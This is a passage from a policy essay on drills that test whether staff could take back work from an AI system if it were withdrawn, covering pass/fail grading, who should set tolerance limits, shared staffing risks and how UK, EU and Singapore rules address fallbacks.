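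Averages can also produce odd rankings. *When Not to Automate* (2026) proposes a method for deciding which jobs organisations should keep in human hands. Part of the method scores how hard it would be to recover from losing an automated system, with higher scores for harder cases. Half the score depends on whether a manual backup exists (0.3 if it does, 0.7 if not), and half on how much downtime the work can tolerate, up to 48 hours. A job with no backup that can wait 48 hours scores 0.35. A job with a backup that can wait only 24 hours scores 0.40, so it counts as harder to recover, even though it is the only one of the two that people could take over. This may be acceptable for comparing hundreds of jobs, but it would be a poor way to decide whether one function has a working fallback.

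Ofgem's assessment of NESO shows how much an overall grade can differ from its component grades. Of its eight objectives for the year, NESO delivered three in full, made enough progress on four, and failed on reforming how projects connect to the grid, to which Ofgem gave a high weighting. It also fell below expectations on value for money. Ofgem used no explicit weights and concluded that NESO had met expectations overall. That is a defensible judgement of a large organisation's year, but somebody waiting for a grid connection would want to see the separate grades.

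The electricity standard avoids this problem by setting its 24-hour target for each region. A national target of 60% would allow NESO to leave a whole region without power for the first day if the others recovered quickly.

The main objection to an all-must-pass rule is that it fails good organisations by chance. An office with a 95% chance of meeting each of four independent limits has only an 81% chance of meeting all of them. With ten limits, the chance falls to 60%. The scorecard should therefore include only measures where breaking the limit would be intolerable by itself, and the office can report the rest without a pass mark. The office should also report how far each result is from its limit, because an office that restarts 26% of claims has a much smaller problem than one that restarts 90%.

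### Pass, fail and inconclusive

Some results are too uncertain to count as a pass or a fail. A sensible rule is that a measure passes if its whole confidence interval is within the limit, fails if the whole interval is beyond it, and is otherwise inconclusive. The drill passes only if every measure passes, and fails if any measure fails.

The hypothetical office's error rate is inconclusive because its interval includes 8%. The 48-hour time to resume is therefore provisional too. If the true error rate was above 8%, people never reached the minimum service level, and the correct entry is "more than 120 hours".

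The backlog result is more secure, because any error rate within the interval would put the backlog between about 3,840 and 3,920. But another 26 claims a day would have pushed it over 4,000, so it passes only for an ordinary week. Staff restarted 90 of the 300 open claims, which clearly broke the limit on restarts in this drill. If those claims are typical of what staff would inherit next time, the interval for the restart rate is 25.1% to 35.4%, which is a narrow fail.

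After an inconclusive grade, reviewers should gather more evidence, starting with whatever is easiest to get. The hypothetical office has already run the drill, so reviewers can check the remaining 1,000 decisions before anyone organises another. Until they finish, the office should not delegate more work on the assumption that people could take it back. The grade also needs a deadline, after which it becomes a fail. Otherwise managers could avoid failing indefinitely by reviewing very few decisions. Ofgem also put the burden of proof on the organisation being graded when it assessed NESO's value for money. It found no obviously poor decisions, but graded NESO "below expectations" because NESO had not supplied enough evidence of good ones.

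A failed test should lead to a change that addresses the cause. The hypothetical office restarted too many claims because the files didn't explain what the AI system had done, so training handlers to work faster would not help. The system could write its readable summaries every hour instead of every night and include the reasons for each request. The office should then repeat the test on a new set of open claims. The FCA expects firms to repeat a test before they treat a weakness as fixed.

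If the cause is a lack of skill, staff need more practice. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) recommends that operators in defence and aerospace regularly take turns working without AI, and that organisations track unaided performance as a sign of readiness, as they track the state of their equipment. A claims office could schedule unaided work on a rota, without stopping the AI system for everyone.

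Delegating less gives people practice and leaves less work to take back. Suppose handlers in the hypothetical office permanently decide 300 claims a day, and the AI system decides the rest. When the system stops, those handlers carry on through Monday and Tuesday. If their error rate is also 6%, they add 564 correct decisions, and the five-day backlog falls from 3,872 to 3,308. Decisions on ordinary days would be slower and probably less accurate, so delegating less makes most sense for functions where a failed withdrawal would do serious harm.

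Sometimes no affordable amount of practice will be enough. If the work can wait, the organisation can prepare a plan to suspend the function. Whoever sets the limits needs to approve the plan, which should state how long the suspension can last, which cases are exempt and who must be told. The plan also needs its own drill. The FCA found little evidence that firms had tested their plans for limiting harm while they restore a service. Passing a suspension drill doesn't count as reclaiming the function.

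If people can't do the work and it can't wait, Shelby recommends planning how to end the dependency and, where possible, making it easier to switch to another AI supplier. The organisation should also stop citing human fallback as a safeguard.

Managers should not respond to a failed drill by raising the limit. New evidence about harm can justify a change, for example if it turns out that builders can wait 20 days for payment, but the drill result is not evidence about harm.

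A pass should lead to a harder test. The FCA advises firms to find their limits by increasing the length and severity of disruption step by step until they can no longer stay within tolerance. If the hypothetical office fixed its files and passed, it could repeat the drill in a busier week, with two experienced handlers away. Failing under those conditions would not be shameful, since the FCA recognised in March 2026 that many firms would still struggle to stay within tolerance in some scenarios, particularly a severe cyber attack or a major outage at a supplier.

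## Who should set the thresholds

The hypothetical claims office failed its drill because staff restarted 30% of the open claims, and the limit was 25%. If the office's managers had also controlled the whole test, they could have avoided failing without improving any files.

### Four jobs

Someone has to set the limit, run the drill, judge the result and act on a failure. A manager with a stake in the outcome can use each of these jobs in a different way to avoid a failure or its consequences.

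| Job | Decisions involved | How managers could escape the 30% result |
|---|---|---|
| Set the limit | How much disruption people can tolerate | Raise the limit to 30%, arguing that most claimants keep their receipts |
| Run the drill | Dates, staff and cases | Have the AI system finish its hardest claims the night before |
| Judge the result | What counts as an error or a restart | Reclassify 15 of the 90 restarted claims as continued |
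| Act on a failure | Repairs, a repeat drill, less delegation | Record a "learning point" and carry on |

Even honest managers will tend to read doubtful files generously if they have already spent the savings from the AI system and believe that it serves claimants well. Fifteen such files are enough to change the result.

Outsiders can have conflicts of interest too. A consultancy that judges drills and also sells refresher training earns more when its clients fail. A regulator that set a limit too loosely has a reason not to look for the harm that followed.

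Giving each job to a different organisation would be slow and expensive, and some jobs need more independence than others. Running a drill takes inside knowledge, such as who holds which password, so the office's own staff should do most of it. The judge should not report to the manager who runs the function. Whoever acts on a failure must have the power to stop the office delegating more work, a power outside reviewers usually lack. Whoever sets the limit should do so before the drill and have to justify it to the people it protects.

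### The candidates

An organisation's board controls the budget, can weigh one function against another, and can act on a failure the next day. But it answers to owners who bear only part of the harm from a failure. In Gan and Gan's simulation, an organisation that bore 30% of the harm kept far less skill than one that bore all of it. A board also hears about the function mainly from the managers who run it.

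A sector regulator can compare firms and force them to act, but it protects only what the law tells it to, and the threshold depends on what that is. The PRA gives the example of a firm that looks after securities for asset managers. The firm might judge that six hours of disruption would harm its customers, because they couldn't settle their trades, but that its own safety and soundness would be at risk only after eight. The same service would then have two defensible limits, one for each regulator's objectives.

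Government is the best candidate to set thresholds for infrastructure that many organisations share, as it did with Britain's electricity restoration standard. No single company bears all the losses from a national failure, and a legislature can decide who pays for spare capacity. But governments legislate slowly, and a government may itself cause an AI system's withdrawal, as the US government did with Fable 5. If the same officials had set the tolerance for that shutdown, they would have been judging the effects of their own decision.

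The people who bear the harm know things that managers don't, such as how long a builder can go unpaid. They also disagree, since claimants in the queue want speed and those at risk of a wrongful refusal want care. Few have time to study restart rates, and they may ask for more practice than they would willingly pay for through higher premiums. They are therefore better at describing the harm than at choosing the limits. The office could put its proposed limits to a panel of recent claimants and repair firms, publish their objections, and let them take a dispute to the regulator. The panel should also include handlers, because they would have to do the work.

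Companies that insure organisations against interruptions have money at stake and can compare many clients. They could refuse to cover anyone who has never run a drill. But insurers price expected losses, so they would push organisations towards the lowest expected cost instead of a minimum standard. In the earlier example, insuring against all the extra harm from unpractised staff would cost the hypothetical office about £20,000 a year plus the insurer's costs and profit, while practice would cost £50,000. The office might well buy the policy and skip the practice, so claimants would still be served by unpractised staff.

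Independent assessors are well suited to judging results. They can learn the work without having a stake in it, although an assessor whom the office chooses and pays has a reason to please it. It would help if the regulator, or board members with no role in running the function, appointed them. Similarly, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lets the AI Office, which supervises some AI systems directly, appoint independent experts and auditors to help it monitor compliance. Assessors have no mandate to decide how much harm claimants should accept, so they should not set the limit.

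The AI supplier should provide information but do none of the four jobs, because it earns money from its customers' dependence and often sells the substitute too. Its information can be essential, as when Anthropic's tests after the Fable 5 suspension showed that Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities, which mattered to any customer using Opus 4.8 as a fallback. The PRA expects firms' contracts for important outsourced services to require both sides to test contingency plans and, where appropriate, to support those tests. A firm could use such a clause to get a full list of what the AI system does, which the accountants at AccComp lacked.

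### How British financial regulation divides the jobs

British regulators leave most of the work to firms but keep the power to challenge it. Under the PRA's version of the regime, the process has six steps:

1. The firm draws up a fairly short list of important services. These are the ones whose disruption could threaten the firm's safety and soundness, the protection of policyholders if it is an insurer, or, for some firms, the stability of the British financial system. It reviews the list at least once a year.
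2. It sets an impact tolerance for each service, at the point where any further disruption would create one of those risks.
3. It records the people, processes, technology, facilities and information that each service needs, including any that suppliers provide.
4. It tests whether it could stay within each tolerance in "severe but plausible" scenarios. It should also test some scenarios in which it expects to fail.
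5. It repairs the weaknesses it finds and writes a self-assessment, which gives the reasons for each tolerance and lists the scenarios in which the firm could not stay within it.
6. The board approves the list, the tolerances and the self-assessment. If the firm would miss a tolerance in some scenario, the board and senior managers decide whether that is acceptable and must be able to explain their reasoning to supervisors.

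The firm therefore sets the limit, runs the test and makes the first judgement of the result. Supervisors can question all three and press the firm to act. This leaves the detailed work to people who understand it, and the firm's written reasons give outsiders something to challenge.

Under the regime, a firm must also stay within its tolerances even if it relies on a supplier, and the PRA is unlikely to excuse a failure because the firm's business model is complicated. A service that keeps running with unreliable data or output is outside its tolerance, so a claims office would need reliable data and output as well as speed to pass.

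Some of the PRA's other allowances would be more of a problem in a withdrawal drill. It accepts that rapid technological change may be a reason for missing a tolerance, because resilience takes time to improve. An insurer that kept delegating work faster than it trained people could rely on that reason for years. The PRA also lets firms choose between paper assessments, simulations and tests on live systems. A paper assessment might reveal that nobody has a password, but it can't show whether people can decide claims.

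Live tests must not create a material risk of disruption. This is reasonable, but it is harder to meet when the drill involves taking a system away. An office could start by withdrawing the AI system from a tenth of its claims, and extend the drill once it knew that staff could cope.

Firms also choose their own scenarios and may leave out the sudden loss of an AI model. The PRA suggests drawing on incidents at other firms and in other sectors, so a supervisor could fairly ask any firm that has left out this scenario since June 2026 to explain why.

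Firms had to set their tolerances by 31 March 2022 and be able to stay within them by 31 March 2025 at the latest. A year after the second deadline, the FCA recognised that many firms would still struggle in some scenarios, including a major outage at a supplier. This is mixed evidence about the regulatory model. At least some firms evidently set tolerances tight enough to breach, but three years' preparation and a legal deadline did not make every firm able to meet its own limits. Losing an AI model is a kind of supplier outage, so many firms would probably struggle with it too.

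A firm's own tolerance can be too loose for the financial system as a whole, so the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which is responsible for the system's stability, can set its own tolerances. It has set one for payments, where its benchmark is that the system should complete critical payments by the end of the day they are due. A bank that gave itself two days to restore payments could meet its own limit and still cause the system to miss the committee's. When firms decide how important a service is, the PRA expects them to consider whether one of the committee's tolerances covers it.

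### When regulators fix the number

Other regulators set the limit themselves. A central counterparty is a company that stands between the buyer and the seller in a financial trade and protects each if the other fails to pay. European Union (2024) rules require a central counterparty's continuity policy to allow no more than two hours to recover its critical functions. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 153/2013* (European Commission, 2013), which Britain kept in its law after leaving the EU, sets the same limit and also requires central counterparties to complete end-of-day payments on the required day "in all circumstances".

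A fixed limit suits this industry because there are few central counterparties, they do similar work, and the failure of one could harm banks across the market within hours. It also stops managers from raising the limit after a bad result. Claims offices vary much more. A two-hour limit would force an office that handles lost suitcases to keep a team on standby, while a limit loose enough for that office would be dangerous for one that arranges emergency housing.

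A strict deadline can also push people to resume work before it is safe. The PRA says that tolerances should not force firms into inappropriate actions, and it accepts that a firm may decide not to resume a service within the specified time. Any regulator that set a fixed time limit for AI withdrawals would need a similar exception, and would have to require firms to justify each use of it.

A third approach, taken from safety law, is to require organisations to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* compares this approach with the Act's own proportionate controls and offers criteria for adjusting measures such as human oversight to the severity of the risk. Such a duty can adapt to each organisation and become more demanding as methods improve. But the organisers of a drill couldn't tell from the duty alone whether 30%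 is too many claims to restart, so somebody would still have to translate it into limits.

### What AI rules require

The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to stop high-risk AI systems, but not that they be able to do the work afterwards. Under the current text on human oversight (European Commission, *Article 14*), suppliers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can decide not to use them, override their output, or halt them "in a safe state". In the hypothetical office's drill, people reached a safe holding state at 10:00 on Monday. Article 14 has no requirement for the 47 hours between then and steady output on Wednesday.

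The European Commission's *Article 26* separately requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This requirement is useful, but one overseer who can recognise a bad decision cannot decide 400 claims a day.

Article 26 also requires an organisation to suspend a system if it has reason to think that using it as instructed may create certain risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The law can therefore force an office to suspend its AI system at short notice, but it doesn't require the office to have anyone who can take over. Managers who know their staff couldn't cope without the system then have a reason not to look too closely for faults.

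Article 15 comes closer to requiring a fallback. Under the text reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, suppliers may make a system robust through technical redundancy, which may include backup plans. This is optional, and a second copy of the model would count as redundancy.

None of these duties applies yet. The EU's July 2026 amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act itself lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by existing EU safety laws. Systems already on the market or in use by the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private company that installs a high-risk system in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design could therefore avoid both articles indefinitely.

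The Commission could partly close the gap through its guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26. For example, it could recommend that anyone who relies on human oversight as a safeguard test whether people can do the work. Guidelines are weaker than a legal duty, but auditors could at least ask whether the test had been done.

Financial firms in the EU already face stricter rules. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) (European Union, 2022) requires them to be able to leave a technology supplier without disrupting their business or harming the quality of their services. They must identify alternatives and write exit plans, which must be "sufficiently tested". According to Orbiq's compliance guide *DORA Exit Strategy & Exit Plan Template* (2026), an accompanying regulation requires these tests to account for unforeseen and persistent interruptions.

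DORA requires a fallback and a test, but the fallback can be another AI supplier. An insurer that moved every claim to another supplier's model could comply without any person deciding a claim. Orbiq notes that contracts must include a transition period in which the old supplier keeps providing the service. That makes a planned exit much easier than a withdrawal like the one in June 2026, when customers had none.

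Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), issued guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) reports that the guidelines apply to all financial institutions and all AI technologies, and that firms may tailor their approach to their risks. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that firms are also accountable for AI that other companies supply.

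The November 2025 draft came closer to requiring a fallback. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*, a law firm's summary, lists contingency plans for high-risk AI among the controls that firms should apply over a system's life. Bird & Bird's *Singapore* adds that the draft expected contingency planning for AI from outside suppliers. According to Digital Policy Alert's timeline, the final guidelines' requirements on oversight and risk management take effect on 7 October 2027, and those on life-cycle controls a year later. If contingency plans are still among the life-cycle controls, firms have nearly two years to prepare them.

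| Rule | Fallback | Test of the fallback | Numerical limit | Takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | No, only a safe stop | No | No | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 26 | No | No | No | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| DORA, Article 28 | Yes, but another supplier is enough | Yes | No | Since January 2025 |
| Singapore guidelines | Contingency plans for high-risk AI, in the 2025 draft | Not among the key expectations Xinhua lists | Not among the key expectations Xinhua lists | October 2027 and October 2028 |

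Tan (2026) reports in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* that the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) will consult in 2027 on what further guidance firms need for AI agents. The consultation gives Singapore an early opportunity to require withdrawal drills, which would suit guidance on agents because they are more likely than simple advisory tools to take over a whole function.

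### Who knows enough to set a limit

A common objection to letting outsiders set the limits is that they don't understand the work. Someone who has never decided a claim might set a limit that no office can meet, or one that makes handlers rush. The usual reply is that insiders don't bear the full harm, so they may not use their knowledge in claimants' interests.

Both points are correct, but they apply to different kinds of knowledge. Insiders know much more than anyone else about how fast people can work and where the process is likely to fail. Claimants and repair firms know at least as much as insiders about how delays harm them. Since the limit should depend on that harm, insiders have a larger advantage in designing the drill than in setting the limit.

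The managers still have some advantage in setting the limit. The hypothetical office's limit of 75 restarted claims, for example, rests on the 15 extra inspection visits it can make. If the managers reported that it could make 30, the limit would rise to 150, half of the open claims, and the office would pass easily. The calculation would look just as careful, so an outsider who reviews a limit needs to check the figures behind it, for instance by asking for the inspectors' schedules.

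Comparing firms also helps. If five similar offices propose limits of 48, 60, 72, 72 and 240 hours, a regulator can question the 240-hour limit without any experience of claims. But comparison fails when every office proposes an equally generous limit, which is quite likely if they all avoid the same share of the harm.

It would be better for the regulator to publish a fairly strict default limit and let an office use a looser one only if it can show that claimants would not suffer intolerable harm. Managers who know their work can safely wait would then have a reason to share the evidence. The regulator should revise the default if many offices make a convincing case against it.

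In the hypothetical office, the managers would propose thresholds and publish their reasons. Claimants, builders and handlers would comment, the board would approve the thresholds, and the regulator could reject them. Staff would run the drill, and an assessor appointed by the regulator would judge it. The board would have to act on a failure, and if it didn't, the regulator could stop the office from delegating more work to AI. This process would be excessive for a function such as transcribing meetings, where the board could do nearly everything itself.

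### When every firm passes alone

Thresholds that are good for each firm can still fail to protect people when several firms rely on the same staff. Suppose five claims offices use the same AI model. Each has six handlers of its own and plans to borrow four from an agency that employs eight. A handler decides 40 claims a day, so an office with ten handlers meets the minimum of 400 a day. The offices hold their drills in different months, and all five meet the minimum. If all five lost the model at once, they would need 20 handlers from the agency, which has only eight.

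Then the supplier withdraws the model from everyone. The offices ask for 20 agency handlers, but the agency has only eight. If it sends four to each of the first two callers, those offices reach 400 claims a day and the other three manage only 240. With the same timetable and error rate as in the original drill, each of the three finishes the five days with a backlog of about 4,320 claims, above the limit of 4,000. If the agency shares its handlers as evenly as possible, all five offices miss the minimum. Each office's drill result was accurate, but at most two offices could have achieved theirs at the same time.

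Shared suppliers make simultaneous failures more likely. Katten's *Opening Pan-DORA's Box* describes a failure at Amazon Web Services in October 2025 that disrupted financial and consumer platforms for hours, and an incident at Microsoft's Azure that caused widespread disruption soon after. The suspension of Fable 5 also affected all its customers on the same evening. These examples show firms sharing technology, but the evidence that they would compete for the same people is less direct. AccComp gives a reason to expect it, since the firm needed consultants from its old software supplier to trace the missing amounts. If that supplier had withdrawn the software from all its clients at once, many of them might have needed the same few consultants.

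The PRA tells firms to consider how failures of related services would affect one another, including services that share resources. A firm can do this for its own services, but it usually can't tell whether its competitors are counting on the same agency. A regulator could find out by collecting the staffing plans that firms already have to document and adding up the staff each agency has promised. In the example, it would find that one agency had promised 20 handlers but employed eight.

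The regulator could then test the shared plan without switching off any AI system. All five offices would call the agency on the same afternoon and ask for the staff they expected to receive. This would put no claimants at risk, but it would test only whether the handlers were available, not how well they worked.

If there aren't enough staff for every office, the regulator can require more capacity or decide in advance which offices get the available staff. Without such a decision, the staff will probably go to whichever office phones first or pays most. A better rule would send them where urgent claims are closest to their deadlines. In the example, the five offices together receive 100 urgent claims a day, and their own 30 handlers could decide 1,200 claims of all kinds. That is enough to protect families without a home, even if all five offices miss their minimum for ordinary claims.

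An office could also train four more handlers of its own. This would solve its problem and leave more agency staff for the other four, but the office would pay the whole cost and get only part of the benefit. Each of the five may therefore wait for the others to do it, so a regulator has good reason to set a minimum for the group as well as for each office.
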